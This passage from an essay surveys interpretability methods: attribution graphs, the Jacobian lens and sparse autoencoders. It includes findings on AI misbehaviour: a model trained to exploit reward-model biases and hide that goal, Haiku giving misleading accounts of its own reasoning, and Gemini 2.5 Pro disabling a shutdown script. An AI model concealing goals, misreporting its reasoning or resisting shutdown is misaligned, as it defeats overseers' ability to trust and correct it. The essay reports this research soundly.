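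### Building a readable substitute

Features are hardest to trace through a language model's neurons. A feature may involve many neurons, and each neuron responds nonlinearly to its inputs, so researchers can't simply add up how much one feature contributed to another.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the layers that contain neurons, known as MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of dictionary entries. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it replaces a calculation and not just a result. In Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the earlier work on which Anthropic built, each transcoder covered a single layer. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer but can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted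 output of layer ℓ is

*ŷ*(ℓ) = Σ *W*(*k* → ℓ) *a*(*k*)

where the sum runs over every layer *k* up to and including ℓ, *a*(*k*) lists the activations of the features that read from layer *k*, and *W*(*k* → ℓ) contains what each of them adds at layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared error between this prediction and the real output, along with a penalty for active features. The penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it works more like a count of active features than a sparse autoencoder's usual penalty does. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

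Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which often produces a different output from the original. To study one prompt, the researchers build a "local" version that corrects for this:

- They add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real output of the MLP layer and the transcoder's prediction.
- They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, at their values in the original run.
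- They also fix the numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep their size under control.

Fixing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. Suppose a position takes in information from an earlier word with a weight of 0.7. If changing the earlier word's features could also change the weight, the effect would depend on the product of two changing quantities. With the weight fixed, doubling the strength of the features doubles their direct effect.

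The local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because the error terms make up any difference, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to an approximation of a curve near one point. As with attribution patching, the approximation can fail when the activations change a lot.

### A path with invented numbers

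An edge in the graph is the direct effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t*:

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *aₛ* Σ *dₛ*(ℓ)ᵀ *J*(ℓ) *eₜ*

Here *aₛ* is the source's activation, and *dₛ*(ℓ) is the list of numbers the source adds at layer ℓ per unit of activation. The matrix *J*(ℓ) carries this list along the fixed routes to the target's layer and position, and *eₜ* contains the weights the target applies to the result. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's and gives a single number, the edge's weight. The edge is the source's activation multiplied by this weight.

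The following table applies this to a model naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. All the numbers are invented.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Target | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0.6 | Texas | 1.2 |
| State | 1 | 0.3 | Texas | 0.3 |
| Error term | | | Texas | 0.1 |
| Texas | 1.6 | 1.5 | Output "Austin" | 2.4 |
| Say a capital | 1 | 1 | Output "Austin" | 1.0 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0.2 | Output "Austin" | 0.4 |
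| Error term | | | Output "Austin" | 0.2 |

The edges into the Texas feature add up to 1.6. If its threshold is 0.5, the feature activates with a strength of 1.6. The edges into "Austin" add up to 4, which is the model's raw score for that word. Dallas supplies 75% of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 60% of the input to "Austin", so the path from Dallas through Texas accounts for 45% of the score. The direct edge from Dallas accounts for another 10%, which gives Dallas a total influence of 55%.

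Ameisen and colleagues calculate the influence of every feature along every path in much the same way, but they ignore whether an edge is positive or negative. They then prune the graph, keeping the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output and the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. They say the thresholds are arbitrary. Since a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, they also group similar features by hand into "supernodes", which are the boxes in the simplified diagrams that most readers see.

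The percentages describe the run as it happened, and can be a poor guide to what would happen if something changed. In the invented example, switching Dallas off would reduce the input to Texas to 0.4. That is below Texas's threshold, so Texas would switch off too. The score for "Austin" would then fall to 1.2, rather than the 1.8 you would get by subtracting Dallas's 55%.

### Capitals, rhymes and sums

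Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the real version of the Dallas question to find out whether it works out the state before the capital or has memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both mechanisms. Features for Dallas fed features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", and a direct path also ran from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers tested the two-step path by changing features in the original model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing of the three tests, because a change that just damaged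 the model would be unlikely to produce California's capital.

The way Haiku planned rhymes was more surprising. It completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" by writing a line that ended with "rabbit". The graph traced this rhyme back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, setting up a comparison with a rabbit.

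Suppressing the "rabbit" features on the line break made Haiku write a different line that suited "habit". To change the last word to "green", the researchers suppressed the features for both rhymes and activated one for "green". This worked at the line break and had no effect at any other position. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

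The third case is 36 + 59. The graph showed two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for sums near 92. The other found the last digit, with features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

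When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no sign of this procedure in the graph. They suggest that Haiku learned to describe addition from text that people wrote, but learned to add separately. This is plausible, although a graph with error terms can't show that the written method played no part.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and Haiku correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. This is a good example of an instrument finding something nobody was looking for, because it would have been hard to guess beforehand that citations use the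 same feature as arithmetic.

The researchers tested another case of misreported reasoning in a way that doesn't depend on the transcoder. Haiku can't work out the cosine of 23,423. When a user asked it to multiply that cosine by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph indicated that it had divided the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers varied the suggestion, Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer. On a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64, it always reached the correct answer.

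### What the perturbations can confirm

Some effects of a perturbation are stronger evidence for the graph than others. To inhibit a feature, the researchers usually calculate in advance how the outputs of the MLP layers should change, and hold them at the new values over a range of layers. Within that range, a direct effect has to match the graph, because both come from the same weights. The weakening of the Texas features may therefore have been partly automatic. Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the output, such as the change in Haiku's answer, as the most important evidence because they are not automatic in this way.

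The researchers also had some freedom in how they ran the tests. They usually changed several features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Switching a feature off often had too little effect, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. A tracer experiment would be much less useful if it worked only when the algae received six times their usual carbon dioxide.

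Ameisen and colleagues ran more systematic checks. Over 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. They also made the same changes in both the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two models' responses were fairly similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

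Lindsey and colleagues also tried the method on a model whose hidden goal they already knew. Sam Marks and his colleagues had trained it to please reward models, which score answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases, and to conceal this goal. One feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. The model had also begun to follow its poems with a verse about the poem, which reward models supposedly liked, although nobody had trained it directly to do this. Inhibiting the bias features reduced the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. This is a useful check that the method can detect a goal known to be present, but weaker evidence that auditors would find one nobody had told them about.

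### How much the substitute misses

Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for a small research model with 18 layers. The largest gave the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases. This figure often appears alongside the findings on Haiku, which is a different model. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the share would probably be higher on ordinary text.

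The researchers report a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku and about 11.5% for the small model. These averages don't show how much of a particular answer remains unexplained, because some errors affect the answer much more than others. In an example graph from the small model, 61% of the influence on the output led back to words in the prompt and the other 39% to error terms. With single-layer transcoders, only 37% led back to the prompt. When Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all of the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

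Other failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. In one prompt, the name "Aunt Sally" appears early and the text later ends at "Aunt". Haiku correctly continues with "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model found it. Similarly, when Haiku chooses 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that it copied the letter "B" from the right option, but not how it identified that option as right.

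The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names turn them off. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what turned off the "can't answer" features, but a standard graph doesn't include them. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing questions about Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

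Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases a biased sample, and say that even these reveal only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their estimate that about a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight depends on what they judged satisfying. It measures the graphs' usefulness more than their accuracy, since an accurate graph can be too tangled to read and a very readable one can be wrong.

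### Tracing in the original and in a copy

Tracing is easier in a network in one respect, because the layers run in a known order and a researcher can save the activations at every layer. Calvin and Benson had to kill one batch of algae after another to learn the order of their compounds. However, they could identify a spot by running a known chemical on the same paper, and researchers have no such reference sample for a feature. From examples of text alone, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding 6 and 9. They corrected the mistake by testing the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but no equivalent test exists for a feature such as refusal.

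Carbon atoms also differ from the quantities in a graph. An atom can be in only one molecule at a time, so a biochemist can compare the radioactivity in the spots with the amount the algae took up, and look for a missing compound if the totals disagree. A feature can contribute at full strength to a hundred other features, and some of its contributions can be negative. The edges into a feature do add up, but the error terms guarantee this, so the researcher has to check how large the error terms are to tell whether something is missing.

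The most important difference is that carbon-14 travels through the living algae, while an attribution is calculated in a substitute that researchers have trained to imitate the original model. Algae take up carbon-14 slightly more slowly than ordinary carbon, but they process it with their own enzymes. In 1955 the biochemist Efraim Racker produced sugar from carbon dioxide with a mixture of enzymes outside any living cell. His experiment showed that such a set of reactions could work, whereas the labeled algae showed what cells do. Like Racker's experiment, an attribution graph on its own shows only how a process could work, and researchers have to return to the original model to find out whether it works that way.

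The cross-layer design makes the graphs easier to read but increases this risk. In one puzzle, Zagreb is paired with Croatia and the model must find the match for Copenhagen. Single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. But the longer version contained features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism, much as a one-minute exposure to carbon-14 hides the order of the first few compounds.

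### The comparison with a wiring diagram

An attribution graph is closer to a record of the signals that passed through a brain during one thought than to a wiring diagram of the brain. It leaves out every feature that is inactive on the prompt, and the weight between two features depends partly on attention patterns that change from one prompt to the next. A wiring diagram, such as the nearly complete one biologists have had since 1986 for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, shows which cells connect, whether or not they are active.

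A model's weights are the equivalent of the worm's wiring diagram, but they don't connect meaningful units. Ameisen and colleagues tried to make a diagram that does. They calculated one set of weights between transcoder features that applies to every prompt, and they call it a "connectome" of the replacement model. Many of the strongest connections made no sense. Millions of features share the same space, so two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, and that connection has no effect.

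They got more sensible results by adjusting each weight for how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = weight × mean(*aₛaₜ*) / mean(*aₜ*)

If the two features are never active on the same token, *aₛaₜ* is always zero, and so is the adjusted weight. Unfortunately, this also removes the strongest inhibitory connections, because a feature that always prevents another from becoming active is never active together with it. For addition, the researchers avoided the problem by considering only features that are active on sums, and most of the connections then made sense. The comparison with a wiring diagram therefore fits these studies of narrow tasks reasonably well, but a graph of a single prompt shows less than a wiring diagram would.

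### What one good graph can establish

In Galison's terms, the case studies belong to the image tradition, which relies on single detailed pictures. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", which is close to the idea of a golden event. One picture can show that something exists if it rules out the alternatives. In Anderson's 1932 photograph, a particle passed through a lead plate, and its track curved more sharply on the side where it had slowed down. This showed which way the particle was going, and the direction of the curve then showed that its charge was positive. The track was also too long for a proton with that curvature.

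The perturbations serve the same purpose as the lead plate. Without them, the graph of the rabbit couplet would not rule out that the features on the line break had no effect, or existed only in the substitute model. The researchers changed the couplet's last word by changing those features at the line break, and could not do so at any other position, so it is hard to deny that Haiku used them. The claim that the model planned a rhyme is well supported for this poem.

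A single graph can't show how often the model plans, or whether other models do. The test on 25 poems covers more cases, but it measures how well an artificial plan works, not how often Haiku makes one of its own. If the researchers tried both words in every poem, they succeeded in about 35 of 50 attempts, so the true success rate for similar poems is probably between 56% and 81%. The figure of about half the poems is closer to a measure of how often Haiku plans, but it also depends on how many plans the transcoder misses. Physicists in the logic tradition faced the same problem when a counter missed some of the particles, and they measured the counter's efficiency with a known source. Researchers could similarly train models to plan in known ways and count how many of the plans appear in the graphs.

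Selection bias is another reason to want statistics. Attribution graphs work best when the interesting part of a calculation takes place in the MLP layers, and researchers publish the ones they can make sense of. Haiku might well use neat intermediate steps more often in the published cases than in general, and many more graphs selected the same way would not correct for that.

### Replications, tools and a simpler rival

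Few groups could check the original results directly, because Haiku's weights are private and training transcoders takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one on a high-end Nvidia H100 chip takes about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. On May 29, 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for making graphs of popular open models, and a website run by Neuronpedia for exploring them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) later added a library for training cross-layer transcoders.

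Goodfire tried the method on a calculation that researchers already understood, which is a good test because the graph can be checked against the known mechanism. When GPT-2 completes a sentence saying that something lasted from 1732 to 17__, it tends to choose a number above 32, and a 2023 paper had worked out how. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* concludes that transcoders can find interesting structure with only some human guidance, but also reports hints that they may divide up the calculation differently from the earlier analysis.

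In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The work is valuable but not fully independent, because several of the original authors took part. The same month, Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced that users of Neuronpedia's website could also change features and see the effect, so anyone can now run a simple perturbation test.

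Other groups have extended the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts pictures and text, and still relies on human experts to turn each graph into a final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to models that generate images, and compares features chosen from the graph with a baseline of features chosen only because they were active at the same time. When used to correct a model's habit of giving objects particular colors, the features from the graph succeeded more often and ruined the object less often, though on one of the models they still ruined about a third of the objects.

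Some newer work tries to make the graphs depend less on individual judgment. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically, which would leave researchers less freedom than drawing supernodes by hand. It also describes a study of rhyme planning by Hanna and Ameisen that sets two conditions in advance: the model must represent the word before writing it, and this representation must affect what it writes. Neuronpedia (2026) lists a project that looks for small patterns of connections across attribution graphs, which is a step towards statistics. It also lists a tool from the OpenMOSS group that includes attention in the tracing, which addresses what Ameisen and colleagues consider one of the most important gaps in their method.

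The strongest challenge is that researchers may not need a substitute model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons provide as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoders do, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly beat neurons on their measures, but transcoders are a different kind of dictionary from sparse autoencoders, and Ameisen's team also expected graphs made from neurons to be informative. If such graphs are readable enough, researchers could do without the transcoder and its error terms and trace circuits in the original model, as Calvin and Benson traced carbon in the algae themselves.

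## Whether tools or concepts have led interpretability

Researchers built most of the earlier instruments to solve problems within interpretability, such as neurons they couldn't interpret. But the Jacobian lens began with a theory about the human brain. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used the lens to look in language models for the global workspace that neuroscientists had proposed in people.

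According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, the brain contains many specialized processors that work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious, meaning we can report it and reason with it, when it enters a small shared workspace that all the processors can read. Neuroscientists usually test whether information is conscious by asking people what they noticed, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of an activation that a model could put into words.

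### How the Jacobian lens works

Every layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts this list into a score for every possible next token. Partway through the model, the list is in a different form, so the matrix often produces meaningless scores.

The Jacobian lens adds a translation step. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Each entry here gives the change in one number of the final list when one number of the intermediate list rises by a tiny amount. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these tables for 1,000 texts and averaged them:

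*J*(ℓ) = mean of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), with *t′* ≥ *t*

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the list at layer ℓ and position *t*. The average covers all the texts, all positions *t*, and every position *t′* from *t* onward, so it includes effects on much later words. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by *J*(ℓ) and applies the model's usual final step, which gives a ranked list of words.

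An example with invented numbers shows why the averaging matters. Suppose a researcher shifts an activation slightly in the same direction in three texts and measures how much this promotes each of three words.

| Text | "spider" | "eight" | "Halloween" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how many legs an animal has | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Asks for the animal's name | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells a story set in October | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
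| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the text about legs, the push mainly promotes "eight", but on average it promotes "spider", which better describes what the direction represents.

An older method, the logit lens, skips the translation and applies the final matrix directly. Gurnee and colleagues find that the two methods agree closely in the last few layers, and that the Jacobian lens gives readable results in earlier layers where the logit lens does not. In the first third of the model, even the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise.

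### The J-space

The lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary, so there are more directions than dimensions in the activation, and almost any activation could be written as a sum of them in many ways. As with sparse autoencoders, the researchers choose among these ways by assuming that few directions are active at once. They define the J-space as all the sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of its variance.

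To find out whether a model uses this small part, the researchers swapped one word for another inside it. They measured how strongly an activation pointed in each word's direction, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

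The researchers had selected these directions for their effect on the model's words, so some effect was guaranteed. For a better test, they made representations without the lens by averaging activations over prompts that all implied the same thing, such as China. They split each representation into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed.

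The theory also predicts that well-practiced skills do not need the workspace. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
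| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at every position had a comparable effect. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero when the removal covered enough layers. It did much better on math problems when it wrote out the steps, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what the J-space does.

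This is good evidence that the J-space does something special, but the workspace interpretation has weak points. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, which would make the prediction about automatic tasks impossible to falsify. They also admit that they can't predict which tasks will need it.

The evidence for broadcasting, meaning that many parts of the model read the same representation, is mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that exchanging the representation of "France" for that of "China" correctly changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But across all 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded in only 76, rising to 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

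### Compared with a spectroscope

The Jacobian lens works more like a spectroscope, which separates light into its wavelengths, than like an optical lens. Around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element gives off its own set of bright lines when heated in a flame. A chemist can identify the elements in a sample by comparing its lines with a catalogue. The Jacobian lens similarly compares an activation with a catalogue that contains one direction for each token.

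Both instruments can identify only what is in their catalogue, but a spectroscope also shows lines that match nothing in it. In 1868 astronomers saw a yellow line in the Sun's light that was close to the lines of sodium but did not match them. It belonged to helium, which William Ramsay found on Earth in 1895. The lens, by contrast, always returns a ranked list of words, so a concept without a word may appear as an odd mixture or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues get some lists that make no sense, but they don't know whether these come from noise, from concepts that have no single-token name, or from something they have failed to recognize. Even "prompt injection", a familiar kind of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words.

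A catalogue can also mislead when conditions change. In 1864 William Huggins saw green lines in the light of a nebula, and astronomers later attributed them to an unknown element, "nebulium". In 1927 Ira Bowen showed that the lines came from oxygen, which gives them off only when the gas is far thinner than in a laboratory. The lens's catalogue describes average effects over 1,000 fairly ordinary texts, so a direction might have a different effect in an unusual text, such as one written to deceive the model.

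A flame breaks most molecules apart, so the spectral lines show which elements a sample contains but reveal little about how their atoms were arranged. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar gap in their readings. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects the three words.

### What the neuroscientists made of it

Stanislas Dehaene helped develop the version of the theory that tries to locate the workspace in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They are well qualified to judge whether the J-space resembles the workspace in their theory, but they also have an interest in the answer. They wrote at Anthropic's invitation, and Dehaene used Claude to help with the first draft.

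Their most useful contribution was to ask for harder tests. In people, a faint stimulus either enters the workspace or fades away, a sudden switch that they call ignition. They pointed out that Gurnee and colleagues' draft had not shown ignition in the model. For the final paper, the researchers fed the model a blend of two country names and gradually changed the proportions. The activation changed gradually in the early layers, but from about 38% of the way through the model, it jumped from one country to the other.

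The theory predicts this jump, but the jump may not be specific to a workspace. It also appears in the whole activation, most of which lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who found similar sharp boundaries in middle layers.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active directions seemed too many, because people can usually hold only three or four things in mind. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any time, and only one or two in a single layer. Dehaene and Naccache also suggested hinting at a concept and asking the model not to name it. Removing the concept from the early part of the J-space made the model fail at this about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name the concept when asked.

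They still see large differences from the brain. The human workspace depends on loops that keep a thought active, whereas a language model passes information forward through its layers and mostly has to write a thought down to return to it. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache expect that question to disappear once scientists understand how conscious information is processed, though many philosophers would disagree.

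The main experiments used Claude models, whose weights are private. Anthropic has released code and, with Neuronpedia, a demonstration on open models, so other groups can repeat the tests on those models. Shone and Dunlap have used the lens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they also work at Anthropic, and they were labeling what neurons add to the output, not testing the workspace theory.

### Which came first

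Dehaene and Naccache argue that rival theories of consciousness would have given researchers fewer concrete ideas of what to look for. The history of the tool supports their argument. The logit lens already existed, and Gurnee and colleagues say it captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. Li and colleagues had used it to find the hidden step in a two-step question and change the answer. Researchers could have discovered much of the J-space with the older tool, but they needed the theory to prompt them to look for a workspace.

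The theory also led to a training method that would otherwise have seemed strange. If a model reasons with things it could say, changing what it would say when interrupted should change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on thoughtful answers. They then tested it without interruptions on reports about software bugs that an agent had faked. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 ethics-related directions from the J-space raised the score to 0.22. On a second test, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement. Because the prediction could have failed, these results support the theory better than another list of words that fits it would.

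Sparse autoencoders followed a concept too. Olah and colleagues had already used superposition to explain polysemantic neurons in 2020. In September 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studied the idea in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network had to squeeze a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then recover it:

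*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The simplest case has two features and one hidden number. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and takes a random value between 0 and 1 when active. The network could store the first feature exactly and always guess the average for the second, with an expected squared error of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Or it could store the difference between the features and read a positive number as the first feature and a negative one as the second. This method errs only when both features are active, and its expected squared error is *p*²/3.

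| Chance that a feature is active | Error when storing one feature | Error when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both is better when *p* is below 4/7 (about 57%). Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. With five features and two hidden numbers, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

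These results showed that superposition can happen and when it helps a model, but they could not show that real language models use it. The paper proposed dealing with superposition by finding the overlapping directions after training. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported recovering known features from artificial data with sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues and Huben and colleagues published their work on language models later.

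But the general technique was much older. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a similar sparsity assumption to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and in 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied it to a language model. Superposition was itself meant to explain polysemantic neurons, which researchers had discovered using earlier tools, dataset examples and feature visualization. The full order was therefore a tool, a puzzle, a concept and another tool, which resembles Jogalekar's suggestion that tools and concepts take turns.

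### Findings that nobody was looking for

A tool built on a concept can still lead to unexpected findings. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes students who were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up and came across dictionary entries that were active only when a model could recall facts about the person or thing mentioned. By changing these entries, they could make the model invent answers or say that it didn't know. The table lists this case with others in which the result surprised the researchers or wasn't what they had set out to find.

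| Finding | Tool |
|---|---|
| Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things | Dataset examples and feature visualization |
| Middle layers matter when a model recalls a fact | Activation patching |
| Computer data that decodes into ordinary text has its own dictionary entry | Sparse autoencoder |
| A model represents whether it recognizes a name | Sparse autoencoder |
| A model chooses a rhyme before writing the line | Attribution graph |
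| A model uses an addition feature to work out a journal's date | Attribution graph |
| A "thought" that a model later reports is present while it reads the question | Jacobian lens |
| Training a model to reason seems mainly to teach it when to reconsider | Comparing word probabilities before and after training |

The list leaves out experiments that went as expected, so it can't show how often a tool surprises its users. But the last finding shows that surprises don't require sophisticated instruments. It began with a simple comparison of probabilities, in which the largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait".

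Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. After they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied.

### What Cammarata's rereading implies

The first finding in the table is now in doubt. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, researchers spent several years explaining and correcting for polysemanticity that came partly from their own mistaken descriptions of neurons. Superposition could still occur elsewhere in a network, but it would no longer serve as the explanation for polysemantic neurons, the role that made it famous.

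This is a problem for a simple version of Dyson's thesis, in which instruments supply facts and theorists explain them. The photographs did activate the cat and car neuron, but calling their subjects "unrelated things" was an interpretation. Once researchers had a good explanation of why a neuron would respond to unrelated things, they had less reason to look at the photographs again. A concept can therefore make researchers less likely to correct a mistaken observation, as well as lead them to a useful tool.

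Cammarata credits both better tools and a new question. His AI agents would not have helped much if they had kept looking for lists of objects, and the new question alone would not have let him cover hundreds of neurons. His work also depended on the older concept of superposition, which gave him a prediction to test when he trained networks of different sizes.

### Better instruments first

Many researchers, particularly at Anthropic, expect a science to develop from better instruments. Olah and colleagues based this hope on the history of the microscope, and Lindsey and colleagues proposed judging their method by the discoveries it makes possible. A stronger reason is that researchers made most of the findings in the table without a theory that predicted them, so anyone who insisted on a theory before looking would have missed them.

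*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works. The researchers choose an interesting question and try many tools on it without a fixed goal. One project began with the question "What is the Assistant?" After a month or two, the researchers noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to measure how far a model was behaving like its usual assistant character. This gave them something to test for the first time, such as whether strengthening this direction would make the model harder to manipulate.

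The approach suits people with early access to new models, where there is plenty to find. It also relies on good judgment about which leads to follow. Google DeepMind's team admires the results but doubts that most researchers should work this way.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

The team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now prefers to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and to measure progress on a concrete proxy task for each. It starts with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning, and tries complicated ones only if these fail.

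The team now thinks the strongest argument for its new approach is that it seems to achieve more, but disappointment with sparse autoencoders also influenced the change. The researchers had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to make the reconstructions more accurate while keeping few entries active. They say they learned little from this because nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be or what a better one would let them do. They learned more from specific tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, where simpler probes performed better. They still see no sign that the reconstruction errors will disappear. Models have also become harder to reverse-engineer because they now do much of their work through long chains of reasoning and many uses of outside tools.

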